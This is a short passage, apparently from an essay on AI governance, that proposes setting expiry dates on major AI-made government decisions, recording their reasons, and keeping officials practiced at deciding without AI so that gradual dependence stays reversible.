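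The list wouldn't protect against slow changes. Over thirty years, a country could come to depend on AI without taking any single step that it should have postponed, and people could get used to treating AI systems badly just as gradually. To make such changes easier to reverse, each government could set an expiry date for every major decision its AI makes, record the reasons for it, and have some officials regularly practice making decisions without AI. Those officials could then review each decision when it expires.
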